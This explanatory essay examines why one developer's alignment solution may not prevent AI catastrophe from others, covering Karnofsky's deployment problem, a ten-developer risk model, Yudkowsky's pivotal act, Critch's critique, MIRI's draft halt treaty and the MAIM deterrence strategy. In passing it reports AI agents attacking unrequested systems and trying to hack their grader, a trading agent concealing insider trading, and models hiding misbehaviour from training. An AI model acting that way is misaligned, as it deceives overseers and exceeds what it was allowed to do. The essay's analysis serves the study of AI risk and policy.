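# Why one developer solving alignment may not prevent catastrophe from others

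## What it means for one developer to solve alignment while others do not

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it could do otherwise unnoticed. Researchers mostly treat it as a technical problem, but a solution that only one company uses makes only that company's systems safe. Other companies and governments may go on building powerful AI without the method, because they do not have it, do not think they need it or do not want to pay for it. One failure among them might cause a catastrophe that affects everyone, including the company that solved alignment. Writers on AI risk disagree about how to respond. Some want the first developer to use its aligned AI to stop the other projects. Others want governments to restrain those projects, or want defences strong enough to withstand an unsafe AI. A more hopeful group expects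 a working method to spread by itself.

### What counts as a solution

Here, solving alignment means having a method that keeps AI aligned at the level of capability where a failure could be catastrophic. A chatbot that behaves well, but could do little damage if it behaved badly, does not show that a developer has such a method. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* also requires getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI (AI far better than humans at almost everything), so someone who avoids the problem by never building such AI does not count as having solved it. A reworked essay under the same title is about full-blown superintelligence, which is a higher bar than the point at which a failure first becomes dangerous.

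Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, doubts that alignment will be solved all at once. Karnofsky's *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* describes a series of alignment problems, one for each level of capability, with a developer using the systems it already trusts to help align the next ones. If this is right, a company that has "solved alignment" has solved it only for its current systems, and may have to solve it again for the next generation while its competitors are still working on the first problem.

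Alignment affects two kinds of catastrophe differently: loss of control, in which an AI causes the disaster by pursuing aims nobody gave it, and misuse, in which a person causes it with an AI that follows instructions. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, lists malicious use as one category of risk and puts loss of control under another, malfunctions, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

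In 2026, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring its work. This was a small, real case of the behaviour behind loss of control, though nobody was hurt and the damage was slight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a more capable swarm, no worse aligned than this one, could have done catastrophic damage. He also admits that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

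Misuse is harder for a single careful developer to rule out, because an AI can faithfully serve someone who means harm. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone else who has the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, can retrain it to comply. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that simple training steps made the company's Claude models much better behaved, but that making an equally capable "evil version" would be "pretty easy". Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI said in the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model", since malicious users will go to whichever model is easiest to abuse.

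### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) calls this difficulty the "deployment problem". If a company about to develop extremely powerful AI rushes, its own system may cause a global disaster. If it holds back, someone less careful may get there first and cause the disaster instead. Even if it makes its own systems both powerful and safe, other developers are still working on theirs. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which one mine is big enough to endanger all the runners.

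The scenario rests on three premises. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that can automate most of the work of advancing science and technology, arrives this century. The second is that such AI has a significant chance of ending up with dangerous aims of its own. The third is that these aims are hard to detect, because training a system not to misbehave may only teach it to hide the tendency until humans can no longer stop it. The third premise is especially important because if misalignment were easy to see, few developers would knowingly release a misaligned system, and a warning would be enough for the less careful ones.

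Karnofsky then divides developers, governments and anyone else with influence over powerful AI into cautious actors, who take the risk of misalignment very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors together have the power to "contain" the incautious. Containing them can mean stopping them from deploying misaligned AI, or stopping the AI from causing a catastrophe after it is deployed. Either may require powerful AI, so Karnofsky does not advise cautious developers to abstain from building it, which would leave the incautious with the stronger systems. The cautious have to move fast enough to avoid being overpowered, but not so fast that they cause a catastrophe themselves.

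The longer analysis illustrates this with an invented company, Magma, which expects to develop transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Karnofsky calls the danger from other people's systems "inaction risk". Magma's best hope is to deploy safe systems first, so that their good reputation wins them wide use and plenty of resources, and then use them to develop still better systems, keeping cautious actors as a group ahead. If that fails, Karnofsky considers drastic measures, as extreme as governments suppressing dangerous projects by cyberattack or the threat of military force. A real company might face a harder situation, since Karnofsky assumes that Magma is well-intentioned and that a capable international agency trusts it.

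In the 2022 essay, Karnofsky finds the situation "pretty nerve-wracking" even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy and a project can make its powerful AI safe with about 10% more effort, because so many different players could try to build such systems without putting in the 10%. Customers cannot be relied on to demand the extra effort, because an AI safe enough to sell may be far from robustly safe.

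AI Safety Fundamentals, which writes introductory courses on AI safety, gives several reasons why a developer might risk catastrophe to save a tenth of the work. It may misjudge the danger, which is easy when the arguments for it are theoretical. It may expect the first company to take the whole market, and so think it has little to lose. It collects the gains from early deployment while the rest of the world bears most of the added risk. Even a developer that understands the danger may hurry because it expects a worse developer to go first, which gives the others a reason to hurry too.

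In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky rejected the common view of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. A pact that reassures each company that the others will slow down too can help those that want to, but it does nothing about a company that doesn't.

### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 20% chance, over some period, of releasing an AI that causes a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so the chance of catastrophe is 89.3%. If one developer solves alignment and its own risk falls to zero, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 86.6%.

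If one developer finds a method that cuts its own risk to 1%, the chance that all ten avoid failure becomes 0.99 × 0.8⁹, and the chance of catastrophe is still 86.7%. If *k* of the ten use the method, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

| Developers using the method | Chance that nobody fails | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
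| 9 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% |

Each developer that adopts the method multiplies the world's chance of survival by about 1.24 (0.99 ÷ 0.8). The first adopter adds only about 2.6 percentage points because the chance of survival is still small, while the last adds more than 17. Even if all ten developers adopt the method, a 9.6% chance of catastrophe remains, because each still carries a 1% risk.

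The figures are invented and depend on four assumptions that may not hold in practice. The first is that the number of developers stays at ten. It can grow as the technology gets cheaper or if somebody steals or publishes a model, and it can shrink through mergers or bans. The second is that the risks are independent. If all ten developers instead shared one hidden flaw and would fail together or not at all, the chance of catastrophe would be 20%, and it would stay at 20% after one developer fixed its own copy of the flaw. The third is that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. AI Safety Fundamentals describes another possibility, in which humanity loses control because a small share of all businesses deploy moderately capable misaligned systems, none of which is decisive alone. If a catastrophe required two failures, the starting figure would fall from 89.3% to 62.4%, which is still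 far from safe. The fourth is that nobody defends against failures, so every failure becomes a catastrophe.

The 20% figure can also change. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how carefully developers train and test their models and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Developers can also affect each other's odds. If one company's hurry makes the others hurry, a reckless developer raises the risk from the other nine as well as its own.

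The four views of what to do can each be read as an attempt to change a different part of this calculation.

Some people want the first aligned AI to stop all other projects, which would cut the number of developers from ten to one. The risk would then fall to the leader's own 1%, provided that the leader acts before any other developer fails and that stopping them does not itself cause a disaster, a risk the calculation leaves out.

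Governments can also reduce the number of developers by closing projects, or leave the number alone and force each project to lower its risk. If governments closed five of the nine unsafe projects, the chance of catastrophe would still be 59.4%. If only one unsafe developer remained alongside the safe one, the chance would be 20.8%, and that remaining developer could be beyond the reach of any cooperating government.

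People who rely on defence and preparation accept that there will be ten developers and that some will fail, but dispute that a failure must end in catastrophe. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of failure and nine have a 20% chance each. If safe AIs and a prepared society could stop nine in ten failures from becoming catastrophes, the total risk of catastrophe would be 16.7%. This is roughly what Karnofsky means by "defensive deployment", and it is the only one of the four that does not need the other developers to change or disappear.

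The expectation that a good method will spread by itself concerns the 20% figure. As the method spreads, the world moves down the rows of the table, but most of the benefit comes with the last few adopters, who are likely to be the developers who care least.

### How close a solution is in 2026

Some researchers now believe that existing alignment methods will be enough. If they are right, the remaining problem is mostly getting every developer to use them. Others think nobody yet knows how to align AI more capable than humans. If so, one developer may well learn how before the rest do.

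Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* states the optimistic view most directly, saying that researchers' current tools "will probably suffice". Garriga-Alonso, who gave up a job in AI safety, argues that models get better at following their developers' intentions as training makes them more capable. One piece of evidence is an experiment in which an AI trading agent, under pressure from its managers, traded on inside information and then covered it up. Garriga-Alonso reads this as a subordinate guessing what the boss wanted, and notes that the rate of the behaviour fell to nearly 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. The other main argument is that models too weak to take over are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and nobody has found them plotting there. David Dalrymple,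 then a programme director at a British government research agency, also became more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. By July, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, the figure was 5%.

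The sceptics mostly accept that current models behave well. Leike's team tests models with an auditing AI that tries to lure them into misbehaving while another AI judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a good deal between May and November 2025, as did OpenAI's and Google's. But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand the models' output. Once people cannot, they will be training against a test whose results they can neither check nor fully trust. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, takes much the same position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Boaz Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) agrees that alignment is improving, though not fast enough for the rising stakes, and rejects the idea that it is already good enough to leave the rest to automated AI researchers.

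So the dispute is largely about how far good behaviour today predicts good behaviour in much stronger systems. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed on the same question when Dwarkesh Patel brought them together in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Evidence from 2025 models cannot settle it, and the period when alignment is easier may be ending, since Amodei now describes AI as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

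Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, gave Patel (2026) a much more pessimistic estimate the same month in *Paul Christiano*. He said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the risk of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10% than 1%. He also worries that security at the leading companies is so weak that, if one of them built very powerful AI and held it back for safety, there would be a good chance of the system, or the techniques for building it, leaking or being stolen. A less cautious developer could then get the same technology.

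## The view that the first aligned AI must be used to stop all other projects

The most drastic response to the ten-developer problem is for the developer with an aligned AI to use it to shut down the other nine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known argument for this in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can learn and do roughly the range of things that people can. Yudkowsky spends most of the essay arguing that alignment is likely to fail, but in points 4 to 6 he sets out what a developer would have to do with an AGI if alignment worked.

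### From the spread of AI to the pivotal act

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that nobody can keep the means of building AGI to themselves. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI, are all over the world, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so projects need less and less computing power to reach a given level of ability. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, followed by weaker and weaker groups.

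He does not show how he got these numbers, but he had discussed the mechanism with Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher, in written conversations that MIRI arranged. In one, published in February 2022, they considered an OpenAI estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient over seven years. At that rate, the computing power needed for a fixed task falls to about a third every two years, so a group with a third of the leader's chips could repeat the leader's work two years later without buying more. Yudkowsky expected larger gains because the estimate leaves out gains from switching to a different kind of algorithm.

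Yudkowsky argues that an agreement among the leading developers to hold back would only delay the danger, since groups with less computing power would keep getting closer to the same ability. The one exception he allows is a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. In 2022 he saw little sign of even voluntary restraint, and he repeatedly cited Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta, as a careless developer. In discussion with Ngo he conceded slightly more, accepting that governments in control of every training chip might keep AGI locked away for seven years if it were as plainly dangerous as a nuclear bomb and no more tempting to scale up. After the next big change of method, governments might have to control individual GPUs.

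In point 5, Yudkowsky warns against building a system too weak to be dangerous and counting that as success. He remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The same holds for a safe chatbot, however useful, if it leaves everybody else free to keep building AI.

Point 6 is therefore that, while only one or very few developers have AGI, somebody must use it for a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed in September 2021 how long this opportunity might last, and Yudkowsky's best case was between three months and two years. He also thought the act must be beyond what people can do unaided, because otherwise somebody could do it today.

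### What "burn all GPUs" stands for

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all the GPUs in the world. In the fuller version, an AGI designs self-replicating microscopic machines that spread through the open air and melt only GPUs. He says he does not advocate this and uses it as a slight overestimate of the power the real act would need. He believes every act strong enough to work is outside what people are willing to discuss in politics, so he picks an example he can disown when somebody objects.

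He also thinks it would be needlessly hard to align, because the machines would have to find every GPU in a complicated world without harming people or anything they depend on. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind, just as politically unacceptable, but he did not describe it, so readers cannot check whether it would work. They can still use the test he draws from the GPU example, which is to ask whether a proposal for aligning AI would work on a system powerful enough to shut down all the world's GPUs.

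Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In one of its examples, which involves no attack on anyone, an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster, so that one month gives each of them more than 800 years to work on alignment. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis do not qualify, because neither changes the danger from the next AI. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

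The definition is deliberately strict because people who want their own work to seem important have a reason to stretch the term. Raemon's *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) also warns against this. Still, the researcher example shows that an act can meet this strict definition without shutting down any competitor.

Ngo suggested several gentler alternatives to Yudkowsky, such as having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would take a more dangerous system than the one that melts GPUs, because it would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. They also discussed an AI that only proves theorems. Yudkowsky thought such a system might be both superhuman and much easier to build safely. He said he would put it ahead of all other research if proving some theorem would save the world, but he knew of no such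 theorem.

Ngo's other two suggestions were political. The first was that an AI might help monitor every AGI project so closely that the United States and China could run a joint project without each worrying that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky replied that countries have never behaved like this, and that any monitoring they would accept would be too loose to help once the know-how had spread. The second was that an AI might produce arguments and demonstrations frightening enough to make world leaders hold back development. Yudkowsky regarded this as superhuman manipulation, and as about the worst ability to try to align.

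That last reply overlooks honest persuasion. An AI that can talk anyone into anything would certainly be dangerous, but a company can also frighten a government by truthfully showing it what a system does. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, based much of his case against pivotal acts on this possibility.

### Critch's objections

Critch wrote his first criticism in 2022, shortly before "AGI Ruin" appeared. He had heard dozens of people argue that the first safe AGI should shut the other projects down, and at least a dozen had told him they meant it. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. He also agrees that if other projects keep running, an unsafe one will probably cause extinction, though he would say "if the world allows" them to run instead of "if the first group allows" it.

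Critch argues that the first group need not attack the others, because it does not have to do the whole job itself. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. People who want a pivotal act have assumed, without argument, that nobody outside the company will ever act.

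Critch also argues that planning such an act would cause problems years before it takes place. A company that plans to sabotage, hack or threaten its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and other institutions will not trust it or want to work with it. As it grows, its staff will begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. When it finally has a powerful system, the company will feel pressure to use it at once, before anyone can shut it down or prepare a defence. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that the chief executive would have to wonder whether an employee might one day leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company for what the employee saw as the greater good.

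Employees change jobs, so competitors will hear of a developer's plan to stop all other projects. Those competitors will then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and to race harder and take more risks to get AGI first.

Suppose that, in the ten-developer example, nine unsafe developers each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, spread evenly over the period, and the tenth shuts them all down a tenth of the way through. The chance that one of the nine has already caused a catastrophe by then is 18%. If the plan leaks and fear raises each developer's risk from 20% to 30%, the chance becomes 27%. If the shutdown comes only halfway through, the chance is 63% without the leak and 80% with it. These numbers are invented too, but they show that the plan works only if the leader acts early, and that other developers' fear of it could undo much of the benefit.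 Yudkowsky's version avoids most of the problem by assuming that the leader acts before the rest have dangerous AI.

Critch's last objection is about who should hold the power to shut projects down. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that wreck electronics, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or a reckless country builds one unsafely, but he objects to AGI companies planning to build these weapons. He argues that an AGI that invades other people's property is frightening in itself, partly because it might be deceiving its makers. A developer that has solved alignment has less reason to worry about deception, but outsiders have no way to know that it has solved alignment. To them, an aligned AI destroying their computers would look exactly like a misaligned one.

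### Pivotal processes

Critch still wants the world to change course. In the follow-up he separates the outcome, a world in which rogue AI can no longer do catastrophic harm, from the way people bring it about. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices emits electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but what Critch calls a pivotal process if various states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.

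He considers the process safer because it does not change the whole world at once. He also considers it easier, because nobody would alarm others by planning to change the world alone and no laboratory would need staff who think like villains. He admits that it would require solving many coordination problems, and he does not predict that humanity will solve them. He also leaves open whether the immune system as described would be enough.

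Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded gentler only because it was vague. It would require someone to monitor every computer in the world, and he asked who would do this and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another participant doubted that the monitoring would work, because any system complicated enough to recognise rogue AI would probably be complicated enough for a superhuman hacker to break into. Someone else asked what would happen if the system in the United States detected a rogue AI in Russia or China. These objections are fair, and Critch's example does not answer them. They apply just as much to a pivotal act, which would also need a way to find forbidden projects and deal with states that protect them.

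Another critic objected to looking for a single decisive act. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading, and the critic expected AI safety to be achieved in a similar way. Rob Bensinger, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, answered that a general rule about complicated systems doesn't show whether AGI is an exception. He did not think many small improvements would get the world out of danger without some major step that stops AGI from spreading.

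### Would governments act on the evidence?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputed Critch's hope that outsiders would act on what a company showed them. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more infectious or more deadly in order to study it. Governments had plenty of ideas for regulating this research and had seen frightening demonstrations of what it could do, but the world had still not banned it. Wentworth thought AI would be harder to regulate because its worst problems may be less obvious than a plague, and because a huge industry makes money from AI but not from gain-of-function research. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be "vastly simpler" than what he was proposing for AI.

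In the Ngo–Yudkowsky conversations, Ngo observed that somebody in the 1930s could reasonably have predicted that, thirty years after the first nuclear bomb, anyone would be able to build one in their back garden and no government would be competent enough to prevent it. Yudkowsky agreed that the control of nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but thought it had advantages that controlling AI lacks. Not every country can mine uranium, and the centrifuges that enrich it were hard to build. Making nuclear bombs stronger also did not produce more wealth, whereas he thought making AI stronger would, up to some unmarked point at which it destroyed the world.

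Carl Shulman, another researcher who took part, said the treaty against biological weapons had done worse because it had no provisions for checking that countries obeyed it. The great powers did not care enough about such weapons to include them. The nuclear and chemical agreements had such provisions, and they worked. For AI, he said, the equivalent of the biological treaty would be a statement of safety principles that every country signed and nobody enforced. The record suggests that governments can control a dangerous technology when they take it seriously and can check on one another, but not that frightening evidence alone is enough to make them do so.

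Wentworth also argued that Critch had left out the most important comparison, which is how likely a unilateral act is to succeed compared with a joint one. Even if planning a unilateral act causes all the trouble Critch describes, it might still be the better plan if its chance of success is much higher. Wentworth thought it was higher by several orders of magnitude, and that this outweighed everything else. Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act and ignoring the harm done by years of intending it, and Wentworth answered that he had included that harm. Neither estimated either probability, so "several orders of magnitude" mainly expresses Wentworth's confidence. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping AI development, though he still did not expect a ban.

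Some people took positions in between. One commenter suggested that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that good people who find themselves able to carry one out should do it. A developer in that position would know that regulation had failed to stop it from getting there. Another proposed that a developer should first try to persuade governments and keep the unilateral act as a backup. Someone pointed out that the developer would then have to decide when persuasion had failed. With competitors close behind, it might decide that almost at once.

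### After the GPUs have melted

Another objection is that even if one developer could destroy the world's GPUs, this alone would not stop other projects for long. Every government would regard the developer as an enemy. If it could not defend itself, they would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories and start again, in a more hostile world and with a stronger reason to race. To make the act last, the developer would need to be able to defeat every country's armed forces, and then either govern the world itself or control the people who do.

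A defender of pivotal acts conceded that melting the GPUs once would not be pivotal. The developer would also need some way to prevent new ones, perhaps machines that stayed in the environment and destroyed GPUs wherever they appeared. The critic thought that people would design chips the machines did not recognise. The defender also mentioned AI propaganda, which might win governments over without a fight, but this is the superhuman manipulation that Yudkowsky considers among the hardest things to align. Thomas Cederborg argues in a 2024 post listed on LessWrong's *pivotal acts* page that shutting down all the competitors might not gain much time, because a project can also face time pressure from within.

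Yudkowsky accepted much of this when somebody asked him whether the plan assumed the backing of a major government. He counts keeping things stable afterwards as part of the difficulty of the act. He also admitted that, even with alignment solved, he could not see how the world would realistically get into a position to do it, because he knew of no laboratory owner or local government that would knowingly go along. The closest possibility he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore. The questioner doubted that a small state could resist larger states that would want to seize the AI. Another commenter replied that threatening Singapore would be much less attractive if its ally could find and melt any object on Earth.

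A pivotal act may still be possible despite this objection, but the objection shows that the developer needs enough power to hold off every state for as long as the danger lasts, not just enough to break machines. The aligned AI has to be correspondingly stronger. Whether an AI weak enough to be safe could do the job is a separate dispute, and Yudkowsky says flatly that it could not. The objection also weakens Wentworth's comparison, since the unilateral act looked more likely than a joint one partly because people considered only its first day.

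### Which steps hold

The early steps of Yudkowsky's argument hold up in the debate. Critch accepts that other projects will probably build unsafe AGI if the world lets them continue, and nobody in these exchanges explained how a safe but weak system would stop them. The two-year figure is a guess, but the argument requires only that the ability to build AGI spreads before anybody has a reason to feel safe. Yudkowsky is right that voluntary restraint by the leaders would not last forever, but he understates the value of a delay, because people could use the time.

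The conclusion that a single developer must stop the others with a single act does not follow from the earlier steps. It also requires that joint action by governments be much less likely to succeed, a claim its proponents have supported with a few historical cases and their own judgement. And it depends on how bad the alternative is. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that carried out its task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, which makes sense if the alternative is near-certain extinction. It makes much less sense on David Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of extinction, which had fallen to 5% by July 2026. Counting only people now alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, and an even chance of killing a billion people amounts to 500 million.

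Yudkowsky no longer puts his public effort into the unilateral version. He and MIRI have since called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and MIRI has drafted an agreement for governments to sign. This halt, which states would enforce, is close to the one exception he allowed in point 4, a worldwide stop to progress. In a 2023 discussion with Patel about the purpose of such a halt, Yudkowsky said that alignment would not be solved in a few years and that he hoped the time would allow people to make humans more intelligent. Arbital lists a large enough increase in human intelligence as a possible pivotal act.

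## The view that governments must stop or restrain the other developers

Governments can lawfully restrain a reckless developer in ways that a company cannot. They can license chip factories, send inspectors, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force. In 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with members willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Two proposals from 2025 describe in more detail how states might restrain the remaining developers. In one, MIRI wants the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. In the other, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect the great powers to hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

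### MIRI's worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity will die out if anyone builds superintelligence with methods even remotely like today's. Two months later, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It relies on the weaker premise that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

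They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

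These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They add the stricter limit on further training of older models because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot take those weights back, but they can restrict further training on them.

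Within 120 days, each country would have to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities or declare the data centres that already house them. A cluster would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Someone cheating with a cluster just under the limit could train a small model of 10²² operations unnoticed in about a week, but a forbidden model of 10²⁴ operations would take about two years.

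Inspectors would watch the declared chips with cameras and power meters, and could rerun some computations to check that the owners had reported them truthfully. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables might prevent a data centre from training large models while still letting it serve customers. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

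The weakest part of this system is the council that runs it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree before inspectors can demand access to a suspected secret site. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own soil. The other would still have its spies and the right to act alone, but it would lose the quickest peaceful way to find out whether its suspicion was correct.

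Enforcement begins with diplomacy, trade restrictions and sanctions. If these fail, or there is no time for them, any member may take "protective actions" such as sabotaging a project's computers, seizing its chips or bombing its hardware. The action must be proportionate and end once the threat has gone. The other members promise not to retaliate. These rules also apply to countries that never signed. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

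### What a halt does about the last unwilling developer

Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must cover every developer. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. They expect a coalition led by both powers to persuade nearly every other country to join, partly because members could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision. The coalition would use force against any developer that still refused to halt. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents: Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

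Scher and colleagues also cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. Most people consider that treaty a success because few countries have nuclear weapons, even though a handful acquired them outside it. For an AI treaty, even one such exception would be too many if a single superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes. Scher and colleagues compare the danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They want stricter compliance than the nuclear treaty has achieved, but admit it is hard to predict whether their measures would secure it.

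The halt would also bind a developer that had solved alignment, and its announcement of a solution would not be enough to restart training. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments lift the restrictions only after researchers have spent years solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods work, and after strong controls on misuse and theft are in place. Even then, they envisage a single project under global monitoring. These conditions address a problem Critch raised about pivotal acts, that outsiders cannot tell whether a company's AI is really aligned. The halt therefore still needs an alignment solution, but it gives researchers more time to find one and requires them to convince people outside the company. If the solution takes decades, the world goes without more capable AI for decades, which Scher and colleagues accept.

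They did not think that either the United States or China was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. Their draft includes a possible path in stages, starting with joint declarations and shared information about data centres. Delay would make an agreement harder to enforce, though. The rules concentrate on training, on the assumption that existing models are safe to run. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use it, which is harder to check. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought models were not obviously at that point. Amodei's 2026 description of AI overtaking people in one field after another suggests that the assumption is becoming less reliable.

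### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the same abilities that would justify stopping, and that without a way to check on each other, rivals would carry on in secret. They instead expect states to sabotage a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, and they build their strategy on that. A country that alone had superintelligence might invent weapons that made other countries' nuclear forces useless, and those countries could not trust its promises.

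They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. The resemblance is loose, because MAIM depends on sabotage before a project succeeds rather than retaliation after an attack. Each state knows that a bid for dominance will probably be sabotaged, so it has less reason to make one.

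The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next. A state that started one might pull far ahead within months, or lose control of what it had built. Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that even allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

Rivals would begin by spying, move on to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, then strike the data centres physically, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think such attacks are feasible because the biggest data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most companies have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. To make the standoff less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues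 want states to tell each other what would provoke them, build large data centres far from cities and gradually accept inspections.

None of this would deter a terrorist group, which may have no data centre to lose. For such groups the paper proposes nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of their hands. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, license their export and pursue smugglers. Chips could also check their own location and stop working if moved without permission. Companies would guard the weights of their most dangerous models against spies and their own staff, protect sensitive research information, and stop unknown users from getting help with weapons.

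Hendrycks and colleagues think states would sabotage the last unwilling developer if its project were large, and try to keep it from getting the chips or weights it needs if the project were small. Solving alignment would not exempt a developer from sabotage. China would fear a superintelligence that faithfully obeyed the American government, so the developer that solved alignment might become the first target.

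MAIM does not require anyone to solve alignment soon, because its main purpose is to discourage the recursion in which control would be hardest. But it only postpones the problem. One outcome Hendrycks and colleagues hope for is a slow recursion supervised by several countries that accept very little risk and share the benefits, and those countries would still need a way to control the AIs.

### Whether a rival's progress can be seen

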